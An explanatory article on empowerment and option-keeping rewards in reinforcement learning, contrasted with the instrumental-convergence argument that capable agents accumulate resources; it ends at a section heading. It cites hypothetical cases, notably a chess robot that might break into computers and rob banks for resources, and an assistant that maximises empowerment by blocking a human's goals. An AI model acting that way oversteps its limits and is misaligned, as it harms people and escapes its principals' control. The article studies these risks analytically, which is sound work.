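# Empowerment and option-keeping rewards versus resource accumulation

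## What separates keeping options open from accumulating resources?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward usually tracks success at a task, such as scoring points in a game. Some researchers instead use rewards that aren't tied to a task. One family of these, option-keeping rewards, rises with the number or variety of futures the agent could still bring about. The best known is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in *Empowerment* (2005) as a general measure of an agent's control over what it perceives.

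A separate literature in AI safety concerns resources, meaning stocks such as energy, material, money or computing time that an agent can hold and use for many purposes. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, and Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that sufficiently capable agents with almost any goal would try to acquire more resources. A reward for options and a reward for money can lead an agent to take opposite actions, though the two ideas are easy to confuse because money in the bank is an everyday example of having options.

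Suppose an agent is in a closet one cell wide, holding a single coin. The only way out is a gate to the east, which takes the coin, lets the agent through and then stays open. The gate leads to a large hall with no coins in it. If the agent's reward is the number of coins it holds (an accumulation reward), going through the gate lowers the reward from one to zero, so the agent stays in the closet. Suppose instead that the reward is the number of different cells the agent could be in after one more move. That number is two in the closet (the closet itself and the first cell of the hall) and four in the first cell of the hall, so the agent gives up the coin and goes through.

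### Agents, states and rewards

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, a discount factor and a distribution over starting states (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019, *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*). A state describes the situation at one moment. In the gate example, it includes the agent's position, the number of coins it holds and whether the gate is open. An action is something the agent can do in a single step, which here is a move north, south, east or west. After each action the environment returns a new state and a reward. The agent looks for a policy, a rule that assigns actions to states, with the highest expected total reward.

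The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of its original value. A gridworld is an MDP laid out on square cells, like the closet and the hall. Researchers use gridworlds because they can often work out every possible outcome exactly.

Aubret and colleagues call a reward extrinsic when an expert has written it for a particular task. An intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own actions, observations and model of the world rather than from success at an assigned task. In their example, one student does mathematics homework for the grade, which is an extrinsic reward, and another does it because it is interesting, which is an intrinsic one. They also report a stricter condition, set out by the robotics researchers Oudeyer and Kaplan in 2008,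 that an intrinsic reward must not depend on what the observations mean. A count of reachable cells meets this condition, but a count of coins does not, because somebody has to tell the agent which part of its observation is the coins. An option-keeping agent is not told which things are valuable, so if it comes to treat coins as valuable, that must be because of what coins do in its environment.

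### Empowerment in bits

Counting cells is enough at the gate because every move there has a certain result. To handle uncertain results as well, Klyubin and colleagues turned to Claude Shannon's theory of communication. In that theory a sender puts a signal into a channel and a receiver gets a signal that may differ from it. The channel's capacity is the most information it can carry, maximised over all ways of choosing the inputs. Klyubin and colleagues made the agent both sender and receiver: it sends actions into the world and later reads its own sensor. The n-step empowerment of the agent is the capacity of that channel:

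E = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here A is the sequence of the agent's next n actions, where n is called the horizon, and a is one particular sequence. S is what the agent observes after the last of those actions. The probability that the agent picks sequence a is p(a), and the maximum is over all possible ways of setting these probabilities. I(A; S) is the mutual information between A and S, which is how much, on average, knowing the final observation reduces uncertainty about which sequence the agent took. It also depends on p(s|a), the probability of each observation given each sequence, which is determined by the environment. Since p(s|a) generally depends on where the agent starts, each state has its own empowerment.

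Mutual information is the difference between two entropies, I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A). Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. H(S) is the uncertainty about the observation before the action sequence is known, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Empowerment is therefore high where outcomes are varied and the agent's actions determine which one occurs.

In a deterministic world each sequence has exactly one result, so H(S|A) is zero and only H(S) remains. Entropy is largest when every possible outcome is equally likely. From this Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, derive the form that most gridworld work relies on:

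E = log₂(number of distinguishable observations the agent can bring about)

An agent just inside the hall has four moves that lead to four different cells, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In the closet, three of the four moves run into a wall and leave the agent in place, so there are two outcomes and 1 bit. Reaching that full bit requires the maximisation, because an agent that chose its moves uniformly at random would stay put three times in four, and the entropy of its position would be only 0.81 bits. Choosing the eastward move with probability one half raises the entropy to 1 bit.

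When actions have noisy results, a count of reachable states overstates the agent's control. Suppose each of the closet agent's two choices produces the intended result nine times in ten and the other result once in ten. Both cells are still reachable, but the capacity drops from 1 bit to about 0.53. If the result had nothing to do with the choice, the capacity would be zero. Klyubin and colleagues make the same point in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, also from 2005, with an agent that has a hundred actions but no control over the world, because all the actions look the same to it afterwards.

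Empowerment measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. Salge and colleagues stress that the action probabilities that achieve the maximum are not the agent's policy. An empowerment-driven agent uses the measure to rank states and moves toward a highly ranked one. It may then pace between two cells in the middle of the hall forever without losing any empowerment.

The choice of horizon can change whether an option-keeping agent has a reason to spend its coin. If the agent looks one move ahead from the closet, it counts only the first cell of the hall, so going through the gate is a clear gain and it spends the coin. If it looks far enough ahead to cross the whole hall, it already counts every cell, because it could pay at the gate and reach any of them. Entering then adds nothing, so it has no reason to spend the coin.

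The choice of sensor matters as much, as Klyubin and colleagues showed by calculating empowerment for an agent on an unbounded grid. The agent has five actions, the four moves and "do nothing". With no obstacles it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 (about 2.32 bits) for one step and log₂ 61 (about 5.93 bits) for five. A fixed box blocks some paths and lowers five-step empowerment near it, to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can both push and see raises empowerment near it to as much as 7.79 bits, or roughly 220 distinguishable outcomes instead of 61. This is because two paths that end in the same cell count as different outcomes if they leave the box in different places. If the sensor omits the pushable box's position, five-step empowerment is 5.93 bits in every cell, the same as with no box.

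They call the visible, movable box an "extra reservoir for empowerment", which is close to calling it a resource. But the box adds to empowerment because the agent can put it in different places and see the difference. The agent does not own or carry the box, and the calculation does not imply that two boxes would be twice as good.

### Sugar, status and money

Resources were nonetheless part of the original motivation for empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues began by objecting that designers have to write and adjust a new utility function, the formula that determines which situations an adaptive system prefers, for each system and task. Living things seem to use something more general. One known mechanism is homeostasis, which keeps variables such as body temperature and sugar level within bounds, but different groups of animals have evolved to regulate different variables. Klyubin and colleagues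 wanted a single function that would suit any organism and that the organism could work out from its immediate circumstances, without waiting to see whether it lived or died.

They listed three quantities that might guide behaviour in particular cases: the sugar concentration around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's social status in its group and the money in a person's bank account. Each is useless to the other two creatures, but on this account all three increase what the creature that has them can do. More sugar lets the bacterium survive longer, so it has more chances to move elsewhere and reproduce. Higher status gives the chimpanzee more choice of mates and more interaction, and more money gives a person more opportunities. They meant empowerment to be the one quantity behind all three.

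In the companion paper, Klyubin and colleagues suggest that someone who does not know what to do should choose actions that lead to higher status and more power, money and control. They sum up empowerment maximisation as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." Aubret and colleagues explain the wish to earn more money in the same way, since a person with many resources can do more than a poor one. Salge and colleagues use the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle in sight. They take this, along with the general preference for being rich over being poor, as a sign that people value preparedness.

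Klyubin and colleagues, who invented the empowerment measure, explain the pursuit of money by the options that money brings. If they are right, an agent that seeks options will seek money whenever it brings more of them. It doesn't follow that more money always brings more options. Hardly anyone would feel better prepared for owning a fortieth corkscrew, which suggests that accumulating a resource can stop adding options.

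Klyubin and colleagues also cite the board game Othello, where strategy improved when players discovered mobility, the number of moves open to a player in a given position. They treat it as a case where what one can do approximates how well one is placed. Mobility counts available moves rather than the player's discs on the board, which would be the natural measure of accumulated resources.

The evidence for the link is also thinner than its prominence suggests. The bacterium, the chimpanzee and the bank account are illustrations, but the experiments in the two papers involve pushing a box, navigating a maze, and evolving a sensor or an actuator. Salge and colleagues, reviewing eight years of work, say that it does not yet make a conclusive case for the biological hypotheses that inspired it.

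### Why almost any goal is said to favour more resources

Steve Omohundro starts instead with an agent that has a definite goal. He assumes that the agent is rational in the economist's sense, meaning that it acts to maximise the expected value of some utility function. In *The Basic AI Drives*, he counts acquiring resources among such an agent's drives, which he defines as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, he names the basic resources as space, time, free energy (energy available to do work) and matter, and says that having more of them helps with almost all goals.

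Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes a robot whose utility function rewards only winning games of chess against good players. Most goals require physical and computational resources, and an agent with more of them can usually get better outcomes. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors, so if it is rational, it will adopt getting both as subgoals. Nothing in its utility function counts against theft, so it could pursue these subgoals by breaking into computers and robbing banks. It also has reason to acquire resources early, because it can use them for longer and because whoever gets to them first can keep others out.

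Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Such aims are instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve something else. Bostrom considers the objection that a superintelligence with no rivals to impress or outcompete would stop at a modest level of resources, with enough computing power to run its own mind and perhaps a virtual world to live in. He rejects this objection on two grounds.

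Bostrom gives two reasons why a technologically advanced agent might accumulate resources. The first is that a resource's value depends on what the available technology can do with it. With mature technology, an agent could turn matter and free energy into nearly anything, including more computation, backup systems, defences, and even new lives and civilisations. The second is that acquiring resources would take little effort. Once an agent can build a self-reproducing space probe, launching one would eventually bring in a large part of the observable universe, so even a slight benefit would justify the effort. Bostrom argues that even an agent that cares only about its home planet could use distant matter to compute better ways of running the planet and to build stronger defences around it.

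The hardest case for the thesis is a goal that looks easy to finish, such as making 32 paperclips, which Bostrom discusses in a note. An agent that maximises expected utility would never be completely certain that it had made 32 paperclips to specification, so it could use extra resources to check repeatedly. Each check is worth less than the last, but the agent keeps checking and acquiring the means to check as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. The argument depends on that condition, because if acquiring resources also lowers the agent's expected utility in some way, that loss can outweigh the shrinking benefit of another check.

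Bostrom himself states limits of this sort. Agents without easy ways to acquire resources, or to convert them into something useful, may not benefit from acquiring more. The same may hold for agents that compete with others of similar power, and a latecomer may find everything within reach already taken. Gallow tested the thesis more formally in *Instrumental Divergence*, asking what decision theory implies for an agent with randomly chosen basic desires. The biases he found include one towards choices that leave less up to chance and another towards preserving the agent's own desires. The second agrees with Bostrom, but neither is a bias towards acquiring matter or money.

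Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom describes an agent rewarded for accumulating resources. Omohundro's chess robot gets no utility from money, and it would spend all its money on a tutor who improved its play enough. Under his resource balance principle, an agent divides its resources among its parts until a little more would do equal good in each. Bostrom objects to the word "drive" for a related reason. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, and nobody says they have a drive to do so. At the gate, then, an agent with a goal in the hall would pay the coin as readily as the empowerment-driven agent did, and only the coin counter would stay behind.

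### Stock, outcomes and value

Discussions of "power" or "resources" often conflate three quantities: the stock an agent holds, the outcomes that stock makes available, and the value of those outcomes for a given goal. The closet and the hall are simple enough that we can calculate all three. The table covers one move and two goals, ending the move in the hall and ending it in the closet. Value is 1 if the agent can achieve the goal and 0 if it cannot.

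| Situation | Coins held | Outcomes available | Empowerment | Value if the goal is the hall | Value if the goal is the closet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the closet, gate shut | 0 | 1 | 0 bits | 0 | 1 |
| In the closet, gate shut | 1 | 2 | 1 bit | 1 | 1 |
| In the closet, gate shut | 10 | 2 | 1 bit | 1 | 1 |
| Just inside the hall, gate open | 0 | 4 | 2 bits | 1 | 1 |

The first coin adds an outcome. An agent that has to be in the hall needs that coin, but it doesn't help an agent that has to be in the closet. Nine more coins raise the stock from one to ten and change nothing else in the row. Going through the gate with one coin reduces the stock to zero and doubles the number of outcomes, but makes neither goal more achievable.

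The environment determines which outcomes a stock of resources makes available, through which gates there are, what they cost and what the agent's sensor can tell apart. If every cell of the hall had a further gate with its own price, ten coins would open more gates than one coin does. The value of those outcomes depends on the goal, which empowerment does not take into account. An empowerment-driven agent will therefore not seek out the state a designer wants if that state is not highly empowered, which Salge and colleagues give as a clear reason not to use empowerment for some tasks. POWER, a measure that Turner and colleagues devised for their theorems on power-seeking, includes value by averaging over many possible goals.

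Omohundro and Bostrom need both connections. For more matter or money to help with almost any goal, a larger stock has to make further outcomes available, and for almost any goal, some of those outcomes have to be better than what the agent could already achieve. Bostrom appeals to mature technology to support the first connection, since an agent that can turn matter into anything can always use more matter to reach further outcomes. He uses the example of a paperclip maker that never stops checking to support the second. Klyubin and colleagues need only the first, which they assumed for the bacterium, the chimpanzee and the bank customer.

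## How much empowerment does one more unit of a resource add?

Suppose an agent with k coins is in a shop where every item costs one coin. At each step it can wait or buy one item. It looks four steps ahead, and its sensor reports all the coins and goods it owns. This invented example is simple enough to calculate exactly how many bits of empowerment each coin adds.

### Four coins are enough

If the shop sells only apples, the agent can finish with any number of apples from zero up to its number of coins or its number of steps, whichever is smaller. Every purchase succeeds, so empowerment is again the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes:

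E = log₂(min(k, 4) + 1)

With no coins there is one outcome, and empowerment is 0 bits. The first coin adds 1 bit, the second 0.58, the third 0.42 and the fourth 0.32. Empowerment saturates at four coins because the agent can't spend more than four in four steps. Any extra coins are left over in every outcome, so they don't help to tell the outcomes apart and add nothing to the measure.

Now suppose the shop sells apples, bread and candles. The agent's outcome is a basket, and with m = min(k, 4) coins to spend there are (m+1)(m+2)(m+3)/6 possible baskets, counting the empty one. That gives 4, 10, 20 and 35 baskets for one to four coins. The table shows empowerment in bits for both shops and for a third case in which the agent can spend any number of its coins in a single step.

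| Coins held | Apples only, one coin per step | Three goods, one coin per step | Apples only, any amount per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 3.32 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.32 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.32 | 5.13 | 2.32 |
| 5 | 2.32 | 5.13 | 2.58 |
| 100 | 2.32 | 5.13 | 6.66 |

With a wider choice of goods, each of the first four coins adds more empowerment, but a fifth coin still adds none. Empowerment stops rising once the agent has as many coins as it can spend within its horizon, so an agent that looked eight steps ahead could use eight. These figures measure what the agent could buy, not whether it buys anything.

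Prices change the shape of the curve too. If an apple cost 100 coins, the first 99 coins would add nothing and the hundredth would add a full bit. For some other resources, only the first unit adds empowerment. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) compares two gridworlds that differ in whether the agent has a key, and calls the difference an empowerment gain. A second copy of the key would add nothing because it would open the same doors as the first.

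The last column of the table never levels off. When the agent can spend any amount at once, its empowerment with k coins is log₂(k + 1), which is 10 bits for 1,023 coins and 20 bits for 1,048,575. Once the agent has many coins, doubling them adds about one bit, or about three bits in the shop with three goods.

The difference comes from the list of actions. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives a general ceiling on empowerment over n steps, which is n times log₂ of the number of actions available at each step. In the apple shop, the agent has two actions, waiting and buying, so the ceiling over four steps is 4 bits. Its empowerment is only 2.32 bits because buying early and buying late lead to the same basket. A rich agent and a poor one have the same two actions, so they have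 the same ceiling. If the agent can spend any amount at once, every extra coin adds an action, and the ceiling rises with the stock. For empowerment to grow without limit, the resource has to keep adding actions, and the sensor has to keep distinguishing their results.

Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, builds a budget into the definition of empowerment. Each action has a cost, and only action sequences whose total cost fits the starting budget count as inputs to the channel. A larger budget allows more sequences until it covers the most expensive one, after which increasing it adds none. This generalizes the saturation in the apple shop. Tsiokos warns that the rule can over- or understate what an agent can do when it gains resources along the way. For example, an agent that could earn a coin on the second step has more options than its starting budget covers.

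How much control an agent gets from a given budget also depends on how its actions combine. Tsiokos compared two versions of a small ring-shaped world with the same noise, costs and budgets. In one version, the effect of a left or right move depended on when the agent made it, so the order of moves mattered. Median empowerment over one step was 1.05 bits in both versions. Over two steps, it was 1.66 bits in the version where order mattered and 1.12 bits in the other.

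### Diminishing returns do not end collecting

An agent that maximises empowerment takes any gain, however small, if nothing counts against it. Under the curve log₂(k + 1), the millionth coin adds only about 1.4 millionths of a bit, but the agent will still pick it up if it is free and nothing else is at stake. Diminishing returns can affect the agent's behaviour only when it has other things it could do, because they make the next coin matter less relative to those alternatives.

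An agent stops collecting when the resource saturates or when collecting more would lose more empowerment than it gains. Suppose the agent loses 0.01 bits of empowerment by picking up each coin, perhaps because of where it has to stand to reach it. Under the any-amount rule, it stops at 143 coins. If it loses only 0.001 bits per coin, it stops at 1,442, about ten times as many. An agent that loses very little by collecting may therefore hoard a great deal before it stops. Bostrom's paperclip maker likewise stops checking when the loss from another check outweighs the gain.

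Researchers have had to add such a penalty themselves. Salge and colleagues describe experiments in which a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by repeated variation and selection, evolved an agent's sensors to maximise its empowerment. To avoid degenerate designs, the experimenters applied a slight penalty for each sensor, so an extra sensor was worthwhile only if it added enough empowerment to outweigh the penalty.

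Another way to account for resource use is to divide empowerment by it. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes empowerment per joule, which is an agent's capacity for control divided by the energy it uses. In the apple shop, with coins in place of joules, the ratio is 1 bit per coin for one coin, 0.79 for two, 0.67 for three and 0.58 for four. An agent that maximised this ratio would want exactly one coin, even under the any-amount rule. Dividing by the stock therefore limits accumulation much more than subtracting a small charge for each unit.

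Other resources, such as spare parts or maintenance, add some benefit with every unit, but their total benefit has a limit. While coins in the shop increase the variety of outcomes, these resources make actions more reliable, which increases what Kiefer (2025) calls controllability in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*.

The closet agent whose two choices go wrong one time in ten has 0.53 bits of empowerment. If each unit of maintenance halves the error rate, empowerment rises to 0.71 bits with one unit, 0.83 with two and 0.90 with three. Every further unit adds something, but empowerment never reaches 1 bit, the upper limit with two outcomes, so a maximiser with free maintenance would collect it forever for a total gain of less than half a bit. An upper limit on empowerment therefore isn't enough to make the agent stop collecting; the agent must also be able to reach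 that limit with a finite stock.

The research agenda *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the agent an energy level between 0 and 1 and assumes that outcomes become more scattered as the level falls. Empowerment then falls too, so an empowerment maximiser has a reason to avoid running low. The expected result is a cycle in which the agent forages, acts and returns to base. Since the level cannot go above 1, an agent with full energy has no use for more. An agent that could store fuel outside its body might have a use for more, because the store would protect it against running low later.

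Reliability can also improve without any resource. In one of Tsiokos's experiments, actions used no resources and only the agent's skill level varied, with higher skill reducing the noise in its movements. Going from the lowest of three skill levels to the highest raised median two-step empowerment from 0.73 to 1.34 bits.

### More energy or more motors?

Coins come in whole numbers, but a robot can push with any force within its range, and its sensors return readings on a continuous scale. Salge and colleagues explain that without noise, an agent like this would have infinite empowerment, because a real number has endlessly many digits and the agent could encode unlimited information in a single push. The calculation needs a limit on power as well as some noise, because an agent with unlimited force could make its pushes differ so much in strength that the noise no longer mattered.

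The simplest case is the Gaussian channel, in which the sensor reading is the agent's signal plus bell-shaped random noise. Its capacity is:

C = ½ log₂(1 + P/N)

P is the signal power, here the average squared action, and N is the noise power, the variance of the noise. The readings spread over a range proportional to √(P + N), while noise blurs each one over a range proportional to √N. Dividing the full range by the blur gives roughly the number of pushes the agent can tell apart, and the logarithm of that number is the formula above.

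A power-to-noise ratio of 3 gives 1 bit of empowerment, a ratio of 15 gives 2 bits and a ratio of 63 gives 3 bits. Each further bit takes about four times as much added power as the last. More power always adds some empowerment, so energy in this model behaves like coins under the any-amount rule.

An agent can get more empowerment from the same energy by dividing it among several actuators, the motors or other parts through which it acts. Suppose it has enough energy for a total signal-to-noise ratio of 15 and has five equal channels, each with its own noise and its own effect on the sensor. If it splits the energy evenly, each channel has a ratio of 3 and carries 1 bit, for a total of 5 bits. Putting all the energy into one channel gives 2 bits. To get 5 bits from that channel, the agent would need a ratio of 1,023, which takes about 68 times as much energy.

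An agent that already has plenty of energy therefore gains more from a new actuator than from more energy for an existing one. Starting from one channel with a ratio of 15, doubling the energy adds 0.48 bits, while adding a second equal channel and splitting the existing energy between them adds 1.09 bits. This supports Bostrom's view that a resource is worth more to an agent that can turn it into many different things. An agent that can use energy only to drive one actuator harder gains very little from a large stock of it.

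Adding actuators also has limited benefits. If the agent divides a ratio of 15 among more and more equal channels, its empowerment approaches about 10.8 bits without exceeding it, because each channel gets a weaker signal. New channels hardly help when energy is scarce. A ratio of 0.1 gives 0.069 bits through one channel and 0.071 through five.

Real actuators also differ in quality. The best way to divide power among unequal channels is called water-filling, because the power spreads like water over an uneven floor. The height of the floor represents the noise in each channel. The least noisy channel gets power first, and the next gets some only once the first channel's noise plus its power exceeds the next channel's noise.

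Suppose an agent has two motors, with noise of 1 and 4, and 11 units of power. The next unit of power always adds the most empowerment where noise plus power is lowest. The first 3 units therefore go to the quiet motor, which raises its noise plus power from 1 to 4. The two motors then split the remaining 8 units equally, so the quiet one ends up with 7 and the noisy one with 4. The quiet motor contributes 1.5 bits and the noisy one 0.5, for a total of 2 bits. Giving all 11 units to the quiet motor would yield 1.79 bits.

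An agent with only 3 units of power would put all of them into the quiet motor and get 1 bit of empowerment, so owning the noisy motor adds nothing. The noisy motor becomes useful once the agent has more power, so how much one resource adds can depend on how much the agent has of another.

When the commands to different motors interact, Salge and colleagues first break them down into independent combinations, then divide the power among those combinations. In their results for a pendulum with a motor at its pivot, raising the power limit generally increased empowerment in every state, but it also changed which states ranked highest. With a weak motor, the agent did best by swinging the pendulum up and keeping it there. With a stronger one, hanging straight down became a local peak in empowerment, because a strong motor can reach the other positions from there without careful manoeuvring.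 In some runs the pendulum simply stayed at the bottom.

The pendulum agent did not collect this power, because the experimenters set the limit. The smooth logarithmic curve depends on limiting the average squared action. Salge and colleagues say they chose this limit because it made the problem solvable, and that a fixed minimum and maximum would be more natural for a robot arm. With a fixed maximum, extra energy would stop adding empowerment once the arm could use its full range for the whole horizon. Coins level off in the same way when the agent can spend only one per step.

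### A resource counts only through effects the agent can observe

So far the shop agent has observed everything it owns. But a resource, like the pushable box, adds no empowerment if the sensor leaves out its effects. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Massari, Biehl and colleagues, 2021) applies this condition to any influence on the environment. The shop with three goods shows how strongly empowerment depends on the sensor.

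If the sensor reports only the agent's location, nothing the agent buys changes the reading, so empowerment is 0 bits however many coins it has. If the sensor reports only whether the agent owns any goods, there are two possible readings, so the first coin adds 1 bit and the second adds nothing. If the sensor reports only the number of coins left, four coins give 2.32 bits instead of 5.13, because the agent can tell how much it spent but not what it bought.

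Hiding the coins has no effect as long as the goods stay visible. The same 35 baskets are available, so the four coins are still worth 5.13 bits. To make an agent indifferent to money, a designer would therefore have to hide both the money and what it buys.

In work on continuous systems, the designer makes this choice explicitly. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a sensor matrix to select which parts of the future state the agent should try to control, adds noise to keep the capacity finite, and then applies water-filling to the result. A motor that moves only the omitted parts adds nothing to the capacity, so water-filling gives it no power. In gridworlds, the designer can simply list what the sensor detects. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), it detects only the agent's location.

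A sensor that is too detailed can also make coins worthless. Suppose the shop agent remembers the order of its purchases and the steps on which it waited. With four coins it can now distinguish all 256 sequences of four actions, which gives 8 bits of empowerment. Coins are still useful, since one coin gives only 3.70 bits. But if the agent also remembers its failed attempts to buy something, it can distinguish all 256 sequences even with no coins, because each leaves a different memory. Its empowerment is then 8 bits however many coins it has.

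Salge and colleagues call the general problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". When an agent can reach every state, or can sense every action it has ever taken, all situations look equally good and the measure can't guide its choices. For example, an agent that looks a hundred steps ahead in a small maze can get from any cell to any other. By the same reasoning, an agent that can already bring about everything its sensor can register would gain no empowerment by acquiring more of anything.

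### Bits without resources

Empowerment can also be high where there are no resources. Suppose an agent has a dial with 1,024 settings, which it can turn to any position within its horizon and read afterwards. The dial gives it log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of empowerment, even though the dial isn't connected to anything and the agent can't trade it or use it for any other purpose. Under the any-amount rule, the apple buyer would need 1,023 coins to match this. An empowerment maximiser would choose the dial over having four coins in a shop that sells three goods, which is worth 5.13 bits.

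*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that gets stuck on a switch with many settings because the switch is easy to control and gives immediate, predictable feedback. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) makes a related argument about an agent that has a question to answer. The agent chooses a distractor that it can set in many ways and learns nothing about the question.

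Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a robot assistant that chooses between two ways of treating a human who has one of four goals. In the first, the robot blocks the way to all four goals and gives the human seven on-off switches that are unrelated to them. In the second, the switches are frozen and the human can reach any goal. Under the first option, the human can flip one switch or none at each of three steps, which allows 8³ = 512 different histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. Under the second, the human can reach one of four goals at one of three steps or reach none, which allows 13 histories, or only 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised the human's empowerment would therefore choose the first option, even though it makes every goal unattainable.

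These figures count whole histories, while the shop calculations counted only final outcomes. Doing the same here narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The board can reach 64 settings within three flips, or 6 bits, while useful help leads to five final states, or 2.32 bits. Adding switches would widen the gap again, so an empowerment maximiser could end up hoarding useless switches.

The switchboard was designed as an extreme case, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. They ranked the states by empowerment and by a score that rises with the human's chance of achieving each goal. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Every outcome in these environments was a possible goal, so the correlation is probably higher than it would be in environments that, like the switchboard,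 include useless outcomes.

A resource in the ordinary sense is useful for many purposes, and most resources that an agent can spend in observable ways will raise its empowerment up to some point. But the switchboard shows that an object can raise empowerment without being a resource, so an agent's attraction to an object is not by itself evidence that the object is a resource.

### What a learned estimate leaves out

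All the calculations so far require listing every action sequence and its result. The shop with three goods has 256 sequences of four actions, but about 1.1 trillion sequences of twenty. Agents in large environments therefore rely on estimates, and the estimated value of a resource can be quite different from the exact value.

The usual approach is a variational lower bound, a quantity that is easier to compute than mutual information and never exceeds it. The agent carries out one of several plans, and a trained model called a decoder looks at the result and guesses which plan it was. The bound is:

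I(Z; S) ≥ H(Z) + average of log₂ q(z|s)

Here Z is the plan, S is the result, and q(z|s) is the probability the decoder gives to the plan the agent followed. A perfect decoder gives that plan a probability of 1, so the last term is zero and the estimate equals the full entropy of the plans. Any probability below 1 lowers the estimate.

In the apple shop, an agent with four coins has five plans, for buying zero to four apples, and its exact empowerment is 2.32 bits. Suppose its decoder has learned to recognise no apples and one apple, but labels two, three and four apples all as "several". If the agent follows each plan equally often, the estimate is 1.37 bits. If it uses only one of the three plans that the decoder confuses, the estimate rises to its maximum of 1.58 bits. The agent would also get 1.58 bits with two coins. Its reward therefore stops rising at two coins instead of four, because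 the decoder hasn't learned to tell two, three and four apples apart.

In practice the plans are usually skills, learned behaviours that each have a label. *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) explains why training may not fix the decoder's mistakes. If two skills lead to similar states, the decoder can't tell them apart, and both receive much the same reward. The rewards then don't favour changing either skill, so the skills stay the same and the decoder gets no better at separating them. Two skills that both involve wandering around the shop could stay that way, and the agent would never discover how much it could buy.

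*Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (2024) discusses Skillset Empowerment, a method that gives a tighter bound and has learned large sets of skills. But it needs a model of how actions change the environment, which a designer must supply or the agent must learn. It is also hard to scale because it has to train decoders for many candidate sets of skills, each with many samples.

A more recent method, in *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026), trains two policies together. The first learns skills, which gives an estimate of how much control the agent has in each state, and the second moves the agent towards states where that estimate is high. Skills count as different only if the agent's learned representation of the world separates them. So a new tool adds nothing to the estimate until a skill uses it and the representation reflects the result, even if the tool would open up a hundred new outcomes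 in the exact calculation.

Massari and colleagues compare two predictors instead of using skills. Both predict the agent's next observation, but only one receives the agent's action as input. The reward is the difference between their errors, because the action should improve the prediction most where actions have the most effect. If neither predictor has learned what happens when the agent buys an apple, including the action doesn't improve the prediction, and the reward for the purchase is zero. The link to empowerment also rests on three assumptions, one of which is that the two predictors compress their inputs in comparable ways. The method measures the information in actions the agent takes, so an agent that never buys anything gets no reward for being able to buy.

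Estimates can also be too high. In an example from Tsiokos, an outside schedule determines what happens next and the agent's actions have no effect. The correct empowerment is 0 bits, but a model that treats the schedule as the agent's own choice gives 1 bit. Salge and colleagues describe another error, which affects methods that sort continuous readings into bins. With too many bins and too few samples, each action seems to have a unique result, so every state appears to have the highest possible empowerment. The estimate would then be the same whether or not the agent had a resource.

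An agent is more likely to underestimate than overestimate how much empowerment an unfamiliar resource adds. Salge and colleagues point out that uncertainty in the agent's model looks the same as noise in the world, so it lowers the estimated empowerment of any state the agent doesn't yet understand. They leave open how an agent could tell the two apart. Until it can, it may pass over a new source of energy because it can't yet predict what the energy would do.

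## When does an option-keeping agent collect, hold or spend?

Whether a coin adds to the outcomes an agent can reach depends on how far ahead the agent looks and on what would happen to the coin if the agent left it alone.

### With no step limit, options never grow

Suppose moves are deterministic and the agent can take any number of steps. Let F(s) be the set of states it can reach from state s, including s itself. If a move takes the agent from s to t, every state in F(t) is also in F(s), because the agent can reach it from s by going through t. So the reachable set can stay the same or shrink, but it can't grow. This holds for every move, including waiting, buying and picking things up.

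The set stays the same exactly when the agent can get back to s, because it can then still reach everything in F(s) through s, and otherwise it has lost at least s itself. An agent that ranks states by the size of F(s) therefore avoids irreversible moves, and when it has to make one, it chooses the one that loses the fewest states. It gains nothing by acquiring things, because its count already included every item it could acquire and everything it could do with them.

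Picking something up can even lower the agent's reward. For example, an agent might be in a room of ten cells with one coin on the floor, which it can pick up but can't put down again. Before picking up the coin, it can reach 20 states, because it can be in any of the ten cells with the coin either on the floor or in its hand. Afterwards it can reach only the ten states with the coin in hand, so it loses one bit, as it would in a room of any size. That loss is small in a world with a million reachable states, or about 20 bits, but the coin brings no gain to offset it.

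If the agent could drop the coin in any cell, it would be indifferent to the coin, because it could reach 110 states both before and after picking it up: ten with the coin in hand and a hundred combinations of the agent's position and the coin's.

### A limited horizon gives reasons to spend and to collect

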